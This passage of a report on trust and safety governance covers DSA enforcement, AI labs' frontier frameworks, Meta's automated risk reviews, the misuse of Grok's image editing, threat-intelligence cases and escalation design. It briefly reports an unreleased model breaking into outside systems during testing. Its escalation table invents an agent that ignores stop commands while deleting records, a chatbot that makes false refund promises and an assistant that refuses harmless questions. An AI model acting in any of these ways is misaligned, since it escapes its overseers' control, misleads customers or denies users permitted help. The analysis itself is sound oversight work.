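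Repeating a risk assessment doesn't by itself reduce the risk. On 3 December 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertising, summarised in Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta had identified the risk in each of its first four yearly reports for Facebook and Instagram, but according to the Commission the risk stayed largely the same throughout. The Commission also thinks Meta did not look closely enough at adverts in which AI-made versions of public figures claim to have got rich from an investment. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company "flat out" rejects this and pointed to the number of scam ads it removes, which includes only the ads Meta found.

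In November the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok did not adequately assess how its feed can draw a user who watches sad videos towards more and more of them. The algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to a press of the "not interested" button. A review organised by type of forbidden content could easily miss this risk, because each video may be acceptable on its own.

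### How an AI company decides whether to release a model

Frontier AI companies run another review on the model itself, often before anyone has designed a product around it. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down.

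Each area except manipulation has tiers that describe what a model can do. A model in the lowest cyber tier helps about as much as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the second tier can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically, which removes the bottlenecks that limit small groups. A model in the third tier can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

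Before release, staff run tests with pass marks set in advance. The tests measure danger indirectly, because staff cannot have a model carry out a real attack on a power grid, for example. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI then looks at slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model and evaluations by outside organisations.

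OpenAI treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. This reverses the usual burden of proof in product launches, where reviewers tend to set aside concerns that nobody can demonstrate.

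Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff present the evidence in a capabilities report and a safeguards report, which go to the Safety Advisory Group before leadership decides. Under the governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

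A capability threshold works like the severity floor, because a model that reaches it needs safeguards however few people are expected to misuse it. The standard of "acceptable" is less precise. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm and leaves a margin for safety, but the framework gives no figure that outsiders could use to check the judgement. Manipulation has no working tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

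The timing of the review has also come into question, because a decision about release comes too late if testing the model can itself do damage. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, and the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was out of date for systems that can hack on their own, and said it was preparing another version.

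Because these frameworks are designed for catastrophic risks, a model that makes convincing fake nudes of schoolchildren could be rated in the lowest risk tier of every category. An AI company therefore needs to review each product before launch as well as evaluate the model, and passing one check is only weak evidence of passing the other.

### Meta's automated reviews

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements to meet. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for instance when a risk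 is new or the team asks for help. Meta was also considering automating reviews that cover AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits them. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in an interview reported in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff. People write the rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the software applies them. Issues the software flags and areas the rules don't cover go to a person.

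There are good arguments for automating these reviews. Software that checks every launch against a deletion rule will skip that check less often than a tired reviewer. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work as long as people oversee it.

The weak point is the sorting. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy, and that some past self-assessments had turned into box-ticking. The invented voice feature shows how the sorting could fail without anyone being careless. The team truthfully answers that users consent to the recording and that the app deletes it after a month. If the team is never asked whose voice it is, the software has nothing to flag, and the parents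 who get the fake plea for money are never considered. Sherman's assurance about areas the rules don't cover depends on the software detecting when a product falls into one.

Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company does tens of thousands of reviews a year. If software handled 27,000 of 30,000 reviews and wrongly sorted 1% of those 27,000 as low-risk, 270 risky launches a year would go out without a person looking at them first. An audit of a random 5% would find about 14 of them. Protti gives neither the error rate nor the size of the audit, and an outsider would need both to judge the system.

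Meta has since automated more of its risk review. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Meta cut over 100 people from its risk team in October 2025. Software was to review low-risk updates, with people auditing them later, and people would still review high or novel risks. Protti's article of March 2026 describes a wider programme that also scans products while engineers are still writing the code. AI does the first pass in most cases and experts double-check it, with manual work as "the fallback — not the default". The article does not specify whether experts check every first pass before launch, which would be a much stronger safeguard than auditing a sample afterwards. According to the 2025 documents, decisions about products and user data in the EU were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

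Neither Meta nor its critics have published evidence on whether launches now do more or less harm. Meta could produce some with fairly little effort by running the questionnaire on old launches that later caused trouble and counting how many the software would have sent to a person.

### Grok's "edit image" button

X, Elon Musk's social network, has offered the AI chatbot Grok in various forms since 2024 (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). Just before Christmas 2025, an "edit image" button appeared that let users alter any picture on the platform (Antena 3, Romania, *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă" oameni*, citing AFP). People used it to undress women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse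 images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

An ordinary launch review would have easily identified the risk in a feature that let anyone change anyone's photograph by typing a request. The people at risk were those in the pictures, who had not consented and might not have an account. "Nudify" apps had already shown that there was demand, so reviewers had evidence that misuse was likely. Sexual images of children are severe enough that any sensible review would have required action whatever the risk score. The obvious safeguards were to let users edit only their own pictures, to refuse sexual edits of real people, and to start with a small release to test whether the refusals worked.

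The button might not have reached a reviewer at all, because it was an addition to a chatbot that X had already launched, and a company that sorts its launches by size could class it as an update. Staffing may also have mattered. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year.

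Vergnolle examined X's legally required systemic risk reports and found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking ages and keeping children off parts of the platform, which does little for a child whose photograph somebody else has posted. Scott and Jahangir report that X's 2026 filing acknowledges that AI can make intimate images cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere.

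Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34, so X should have assessed it. If X could leave Grok out, any platform could reduce the risks it has to assess by assigning a dangerous feature to a different product. The argument seems strong for the Grok button on pictures within X, but is weaker for the separate Grok app, which people can use without X.

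On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying functions with a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The second question is easier to answer because it depends only on whether X sent the report in time. The investigation was still open in early December.

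Ofcom opened its own investigation in January, partly into how X assessed the risk of illegal content. In October it said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. It has not issued a provisional view, which would come before any final decision against X. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could still reach some pornography on X, and X has changed that.

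CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, has stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. Reuters had earlier found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented. The EU has banned AI systems that undress people without their consent since 2 December 2026, so reviewers there now have to treat such a feature as illegal rather than weigh its risk.

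## Collecting and combining warning signs across teams

Reviewers have to guess before a launch how people will misuse a product. Once people are using it, evidence comes in, but each department sees only part of it. The table shows a common way to divide the work, though companies vary.

| Source | Who usually holds it | What that team tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier scores | Trust and safety engineers | Kinds of harm that nobody trained the classifier to find |
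| User reports | Operations staff | Harm that nobody involved wants to report, such as two people planning a crime |
| Moderators' notes | Operations staff or an outside contractor | What the same person did in another product |
| Security logs | Security team | What the person wrote after logging in |
| Red-team findings | Safety researchers | Whether real users have found the same weakness |
| Support tickets | Customer support | Whether the customer is a victim or an abuser |
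| Journalists' questions | Press office | The account records behind the story |
| Outside researchers' findings | Policy or research staff | Private messages, which the researchers could not see either |
| Police requests | Legal department | The rest of the police investigation |

Outsourcing splits the evidence further. *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a 2024 Deloitte study for the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), drew on interviews with 26 trust and safety leaders. Companies most often outsourced content moderation, and the leaders worried about giving vendors access to user data. Limiting that access is sensible, but it can prevent the moderator who reads a threatening post from seeing its author's earlier cases.

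The warning signs of a stolen API key can appear in three different places. An API key is a secret code that lets software connect to an AI model and identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a customer's key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. In a case like this, security staff might notice traffic from an unfamiliar server, a classifier might flag requests for hacking help, and customer support might get a question about an unusually large bill. Each sign has an innocent explanation, such as a new office, a security consultant or a busy month, but someone who saw all three would suspect theft.

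### What three weak signals are worth

Suppose a company is looking for users who are planning serious violence, and 1 in 100,000 users is doing so. Three teams each have a warning sign about the same user, and each sign is 20 times more likely to appear for someone planning violence than for a harmless user. A classifier has flagged a conversation about attacking a building, another user has reported a threat, and security staff have found that the person opened a new account after a ban.

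The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. The user starts at odds of 1 to 99,999, and each signal multiplies the first number by 20. With one signal the odds are 20 to 99,999, or about 1 in 5,000, and a team that sees only this would reasonably close the case. Three independent signals multiply the first number by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which gives odds of 8,000 to 99,999, a chance of about 7%.

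Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are real threats, and each signal appears for 60% of the real threats and 3% of everyone else.

| Users the company examines | Real threats among them | Harmless users among them | Chance that any one is a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with one particular signal | 600 | About 3 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Those with all three, if the signals are independent | 216 | About 2,700 | About 7% |
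| Those with all three, if one event produced them all | 600 | About 3 million | 1 in 5,000 |

A team can investigate 2,900 people, but not three million. About 13 in 14 of those 2,900 are harmless, which matters a great deal if the next step is calling the police. Requiring three signals also misses 784 of the 1,000 real threats, so a company cannot wait for three when a single one is alarming enough.

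An analyst could easily go wrong on the last row of the table. Suppose the user posted one violent short story, a classifier flagged it, a reader reported it, and the moderator who handled the report wrote a note. Three teams have a record, but once the story exists, the second and third records are likely to follow whether or not the author is dangerous, so they add no evidence and the chance stays at 1 in 5,000. An analyst who multiplied anyway would overstate the chance by a factor of about 370.

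Most real cases fall somewhere in between. A crime novelist could trigger all three signals on different days, and two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to make the same mistakes. One rough check is to count how many users have all three signals. If there are 50,000 rather than 2,900, the 7% figure must be wrong, because even all 1,000 real threats would make up only 2% of that group.

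Attackers can manufacture signals, for example by organising false complaints to get someone's account removed, which Meta calls "mass reporting". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that colleagues had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against the replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent those reports, though X had restricted Hui's account. If the claim is true, the thousands of reports had a single source. Teams can guard against such inflated counts by recording the original event behind each signal, with its time and source, so that analysts count events instead of records.

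### The intelligence cycle

Threat intelligence teams use the intelligence cycle, a routine borrowed from government spy agencies. The trust and safety version has six steps, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that illustrates them well.

The team first sets a question, preferably one that has an answer and leads to a decision, such as "Do the same people run these accounts, and should we ban them together?" A broad question like "What is Russia doing online?" could take analysts years. OpenAI's inquiry started from some social media posts that people had written with ChatGPT.

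The next step is to collect warning signs from both the company's records and public sources. The account holders wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Their posts on X, LinkedIn and elsewhere promoted the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel.

The third step is to link accounts and behaviour. One of the users had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for summaries of them in Russian. An article on the institute's website called Germany's government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because machine translation had left a Slavic word for "traffic light" unchanged. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

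Mistakenly linking accounts can hurt innocent people. Students in one dormitory may share an internet address, as may thousands of customers of one VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Stolen keys make linking even harder because the thief's activity appears under the real customer's name. Anthropic found an activist hacker who switched between stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

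Fourth, analysts assess their findings and state how sure they are. OpenAI thought the accounts "very likely" came from Russia. Such phrases need definitions. American intelligence agencies, for example, define "very likely" as a chance of 80% to 95%, and they rate the quality of the evidence separately. A judgement should also record what remains unknown. OpenAI could not determine, for example, how the operators in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences.

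The fifth step is to brief the people who can act. A list of suspicious accounts is enough for the staff who will ban them, but an engineer needs the pattern behind the accounts, and an executive needs a decision to make and a deadline. The analyst should name the person who has the authority to decide, or the briefing may circulate without anyone acting on it.

Last, teams use the results to update their rules and classifiers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers to catch the most dangerous kinds of attacker. This step is biased toward familiar abuse, because a classifier that learns from past catches gets better at finding the same kind. Analysts also need to examine a random sample of activity that nothing flagged, or they may never learn what they are missing.

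### Removing posts or studying the people behind them

Studying the people behind a post, and not only the post, can reveal abuse in material that looks acceptable item by item.

In the February 2026 report, OpenAI describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators later found six of them, each on a different X account. A moderator looking at any one of these tweets would have seen only a person expressing an opinion. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827, so the audience probably depended on the account and not on the text. If the tweets had been deleted, the accounts would still have had their followers for the next batch.

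Studying actors is slow and unnecessary for much of the work. A company can remove a known image of child abuse without knowing who posted it. But it needs both content review and investigation of actors, and it needs moderators who can pass a pattern to investigators instead of just closing each case. Meta's mass removals of scam-centre accounts take the network approach. According to The Record, the company told reporters that such centres run like businesses that recruit and train staff.

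### What the companies' threat reports found

The same February report from OpenAI covers seven operations, and Meta supplied the lead for one of them. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles about African politics, many of which ran on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research records. Facebook's records showed Pages that posed as African news outlets and had managers in Russia and Ukraine, while OpenAI's records showed instructions in Russian that the user said came from a manager. Meta banned the Pages and OpenAI banned the account.

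Refusing a request may achieve little, as the case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement shows. In October 2025 this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and memes online, though few had any views.

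The influence campaign with the largest effect so far came to light in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Russians who used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the campaign five on a six-point scale of impact,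 its first rating that high. A separate Iranian operation got nearly 100 articles into real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, many of them about hacking. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude at every stage of attacks involving more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It got into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft had described the same technique in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. The two companies examined the method from different positions, and Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to the AI.

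Google can sometimes trace an attack through both the attacker's use of its AI models and the victim's systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on information from Gemini, Google's own research and Mandiant, the Google business that organisations call in after a break-in. In May, the company reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google thinks it may have stopped a planned mass attack.

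In March 2026, police forces and platforms met in Bangkok for a joint operation against scam centres. According to Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026), Meta gave the police data about suspicious activity and disabled more than 150,000 accounts, and Thai police made 21 arrests. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also covers influence operations, terrorist groups and firms that sell surveillance.

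### What the reports cannot show

Threat reports are poor evidence of how common abuse is. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Even its larger set of 832 accounts includes only banned accounts for which the company had enough detail to study the attackers' methods, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). A rise in published cases may mean more abuse, better detection or a bigger investigations team.

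The absence of cases is just as ambiguous. Among the cases in its report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models except one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Its safeguards may have prevented misuse, few attackers may have had access to those models, or the company may have failed to notice misuse that did occur.

Evidence about harm often comes from the criminals themselves. OpenAI estimated the income of a Cambodian romance scam from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and warned that it could not verify the figures. Scammers reporting to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. The Russians in the October case asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The Peruvian school event is stronger evidence than the rest of their memos because a news outlet reported it separately.

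Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more abusers were using several AI models. In one case, accounts drafted emails with flattering job offers to American officials, and OpenAI could not tell whether anybody had sent them.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the conversations are private. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were behind the October operations. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it has little reason to publicise its own mistakes. Fortune (2025), relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that in late 2024 Meta reinstated 4,000 suspended Chinese advertising agencies. This brought in $240 million a year, about half of it connected with adverts that broke Meta's own safety rules. Meta also closed its anti-scam team for China. A company's report on scam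 networks could omit decisions like these and still be accurate.

### What practitioners expect from generative AI

Company reports describe the attackers that companies caught. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of defenders. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts from 15 countries, who came from industry, universities and civil society. Each workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. Participants wrote down changes they expected within two years and discussed how attackers might use AI. The researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts and written cards.

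All five groups thought generative AI would help both attackers and defenders, with attackers gaining first, but they differed on how much it would change. Scam specialists expected both sides to become more efficient and the uneasy balance between them to continue. Election specialists thought their side was already losing, so AI might make only a modest difference. Child safety specialists were the most worried about their tools, which depend heavily on recognising images that somebody has already identified. One said reports were growing in some cases by a couple of hundred percent a year while staffing stagnated.

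The extremism group described how supporters use image generators to build fragments of terrorist propaganda into ordinary landscapes, in a pattern that followers recognise but moderation software misses. Reviewers looking at one item at a time would struggle to catch these images, but an investigator who already knows the accounts has a better chance. Participants also wanted hotlines, police, banks and platforms to share signals faster, and one complained that useful work was happening in silos.

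The optimism about defenders may be somewhat inflated. Google researchers taught the participants about AI in a Google office, and in one exercise participants were then asked to write an optimistic story about AI reducing harm in their field. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the workshops may have influenced what people said, and that one group per subject cannot represent a profession. The last workshop also took place before the largely autonomous hacking that Anthropic described in 2026. The complaints about workload and poor sharing are probably more reliable than the predictions, because they describe what participants had already experienced.

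### Sharing signals between companies

For years, companies have shared hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Hashes designed for images can still match a picture after small changes, and companies can compare them without sending each other the picture. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children acts as a clearinghouse for hashes of child abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism does the same for terrorist material, and Kelley and colleagues report that by early 2024 its database had over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct items.

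The databases can't match a newly generated image until someone has found it and added its hash. Hashes from one system also can't be used to search another, so many companies run several systems. The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, reported that 37 of its members used Microsoft's PhotoDNA in 2025, 21 used Safer Hash and 13 used PDQ.

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share more than files. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that they can also share codewords, web addresses and information about incidents, such as an adult trying to move a child to a private app. A company that receives a signal must investigate it under its own rules, and Lantern does not enforce anything automatically. Its 35 participants include OpenAI. Banks and payment firms may receive signals but not send them, and police,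 charities and researchers cannot join.

That design keeps one company's mistake from getting a person banned on every service, but it makes the result depend on how much each recipient does. Lantern's reported total is 353,806 enforcement actions from 2023 to 2025, most of them in 2024. Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists actions against 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses for that year. Its *Lantern 2025 transparency report* lists 31,504 accounts and 27,646 addresses for 2025, although companies shared almost as many signals that year as in the previous two combined. Actions against pieces of content rose from 7,048 to 17,778.

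One large batch of web addresses could have inflated the 2024 figure, or companies may have changed how they count, so the fall doesn't prove that Lantern got worse. To judge Lantern, outsiders would need to know how many signals turned out to be correct. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, recommended quality checks on signals, feedback to the coalition, and possibly outside audits.

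For AI companies, the main sharing body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities. This resembles how security teams exchange attack methods, usually without needing to name anyone, so it is poorly suited to warning another lab about a particular dangerous user.

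### Privacy law and internal access rules

Naming that user raises privacy law issues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate reason, but the company has to show that the processing is necessary and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. Copying every support ticket into a permanent threat database would be hard to justify.

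In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that provide communication services to the public from giving the contents of messages to outsiders, with exceptions that include emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. The act restricts analysis inside the company much less than disclosure. The law is less settled when one side of the conversation is the company's own model. These rules help explain why companies find it easier to share a hash or a web address than a conversation.

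Internal rules can be just as restrictive, often for good reasons, such as preventing employees from browsing strangers' private chats out of curiosity. But if security staff cannot open trust and safety files, and neither team can read support tickets, nobody can do the calculation above.

One solution is for teams to match account identifiers without opening each other's case files. An analyst enters an account number and learns only that two other teams have open cases on it. A few named investigators can then open the files after logging a reason, and the match expires after, say, 90 days if nothing comes of it. In the earlier example, a team working from its own signal would have to read the files of three million people to find 600 threats. With matching, investigators would read the files of about 2,900 people, though software would have compared records on millions of harmless users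 to produce that list.

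## Designing the escalation path

Investigators working through a list of 2,900 accounts will eventually open a file that looks like a real plan to kill somebody. They usually can't restrict the model, permanently ban the user or speak to the police. An escalation rule gets the file to someone who can, in time for them to act.

### What the rule contains

An escalation rule starts with a trigger that front-line staff can recognise. "Escalate any threat that mentions a weapon and a named person, place or time" takes seconds to apply. "Escalate credible threats" is much harder to apply, because a contractor may have a minute per post and no way of checking what is credible. The specific trigger will also catch song lyrics, and it will miss threats made in hints, so reviewers need a second trigger for anything else that worries them.

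The trigger determines the severity level, which sets the deadline. The clock should start when an employee first sees the signal. If it restarts each time the case moves to a new team, four teams can each meet a one-hour deadline even though the case takes four hours in total.

The rule also names a decision-maker and a deputy for every hour of the week. According to TSPA, some trust and safety departments have an incident management sub-team. That team could keep the rota and track deadlines.

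If the deadline passes and neither person has answered, staff take a default action. Without a default, a manager can refuse a request by ignoring it. For example, if staff lock the account after an hour without a reply, a manager who objects has to write back and explain why.

Staff record in writing what they knew, who decided and why. Someone who took no part in the decisions later reviews a sample of them. The sample should include cases that front-line staff closed themselves, because a reviewer who sees only escalated cases can't find the ones that the escalation trigger missed.

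### Four severity levels

The levels, cases and deadlines below are invented, and a real company would adjust them to its products.

| Level | Trust and safety case | AI case | Who decides, and how fast | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user writes that they are on the way to a named school with a gun | An agent is deleting a hospital's patient records and ignores commands to stop | Head of trust and safety, 15 minutes | Hide the post and keep a copy; cut off the agent's access |
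| 2 | A group is blackmailing teenagers with intimate pictures from 40 accounts | Users are sharing a prompt that makes an image generator undress people in photographs | Manager on duty, 4 hours | Lock the 40 accounts; turn off editing of photographs |
| 3 | A hijacked account is sending investment pitches to the owner's contacts | A shop's chatbot is promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer | Team leader, 24 hours | Lock the account until the owner proves their identity; send refund questions to staff |
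| 4 | Someone posts repetitive adverts under cooking videos | An assistant refuses harmless questions about kitchen knives | Senior reviewer, one week | Let the classifier's decision stand; add the fault to the next round of fixes |

A junior employee can safely carry out any default in the table because staff can undo it. Some defaults still need preparation. For example, cutting off a hospital's agent mid-task could itself cause harm, so the company should agree on the procedure with the hospital beforehand.

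Anyone handling a case can raise its level, but only the decision-maker can lower it. The hijacked account moves up to Level 2 as soon as a contact writes that they are about to send money. The decision to call the police about the school needs its own threshold, separate from the case's level.

### Harm or doubt, one person or several

Companies can escalate by type of harm, sending specialists every case on a listed subject. Reviewers then don't have to judge how serious a case is, and managers can easily check whether reviewers followed the rule. But specialists receive thousands of cases with obvious answers, and kinds of abuse that aren't on the list don't get escalated.

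Escalating by uncertainty means sending up the cases that reviewers can't decide. This uses senior staff's time where it adds something, and it can catch new kinds of abuse. But it misses confident mistakes, which both reviewers and classifiers make. A sensible mix is to escalate every case of the types where missing one would be intolerable, such as threats to life, and to escalate other cases by uncertainty.

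Choosing between one decision-maker and a committee involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each person on call has an 80% chance of answering within the hour. A committee that needs all five of its members will be complete about a third of the time, while one person or their deputy will answer 96% of the time. Committees do better on questions that can wait, because members with different knowledge notice different problems and no single person carries the blame, which was one of Zoom's reasons for having a panel. So one person can lock the account tonight, and the panel can decide next week whether to make the ban permanent and whether to change the rule.

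### Stop first or investigate first

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a post breaks the rules. If staff remove such posts at once, they will be wrong four times out of five. Immediate removal is worthwhile only if leaving up a bad post does more than four times as much harm as taking down a good one. A threat against a school easily meets that test, but a rude joke about a politician probably doesn't.

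Harm from a post builds fastest at the start, because most people who see it do so soon after publication. But removing one account from a 40-account scam network alerts its operators, and staff who wait a day may find the other 39. In AI products, the harm from stopping depends on how much has to stop. Suspending one user disrupts little, but pausing a shared model also cuts off every customer who did nothing wrong.

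While staff investigate a post, they can hide it, show it to fewer people or stop others from sharing it. These measures do less harm than wrongly removing the post or wrongly leaving it alone, so they make good defaults.

### What each hand-off loses

A serious case might have to pass from a contractor to a team leader, then to a specialist, a department head and finally an executive. At each hand-off, someone might be on holiday, close the case by mistake, or cut the alarming detail from the summary. If one case in ten were lost at each of the four hand-offs, only about 66% of serious cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would reach the executive.

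If a second route has the same four hand-offs and the same losses, a case fails only when both routes lose it. This happens 0.344 × 0.344, or about 12% of the time, so about 88% of cases arrive.

| Design | Serious cases that reach the executive |
|---|---|
| One route, 10% lost at each of four hand-offs | 66% |
| One route, 5% lost at each hand-off | 81% |
| Two independent routes, 10% lost at each hand-off | 88% |
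| Two routes that share the last hand-off | 83% |
| One route plus a direct channel with a single hand-off | 97% |

Halving the losses at every desk would take a lot of training and achieve less than adding an independent route. A direct channel, such as a duty number that any moderator can ring, works better still because it can fail in only one place. It also bypasses any manager with a stake in the answer. The 97% figure holds only if everyone whose case gets stuck rings the number. If only half do, it drops to 81%.

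The benefit of having two escalation routes also depends on the routes failing for different reasons. Two routes can look separate on a chart and still end at the same manager, run on the same software or rely on the same misleading summary. Ambiguous cases are a subtler problem, because whatever led one team leader to dismiss a case may well lead the other to dismiss it too.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) describes cases in which Meta used automated tools for both the first review and the appeal. After a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, false rumours that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker helped start riots across Britain. Facebook users reported three posts, one of which urged people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. The tools judged all three acceptable and upheld those decisions when the users appealed.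 Nobody at Meta looked at the posts until the Oversight Board took up the cases, and Meta then removed the post about mosques.

The users' appeal to the Board was an independent route, but a slow one. According to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), the Board announced on 3 December that it had selected the cases. The riots had ended almost four months earlier, on 7 August. For urgent cases, an independent route also needs a deadline.

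### Meta's cross-check programme

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used documents from the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen to reveal how a programme called cross-check treated prominent users. When moderators or software found that a post broke the rules, Meta took it down if the author was an ordinary user, but left it up for more people to review if the author was on a cross-check list. About 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on the lists that October, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

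Meta's cross-check programme was meant to reduce mistakes in enforcing its rules. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day, some of them affecting journalists in war zones. But the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, concluded that the programme mainly served business interests. Advertisers could get onto its lists by spending enough, and Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. About 42% of the posts in the list-based system came from the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

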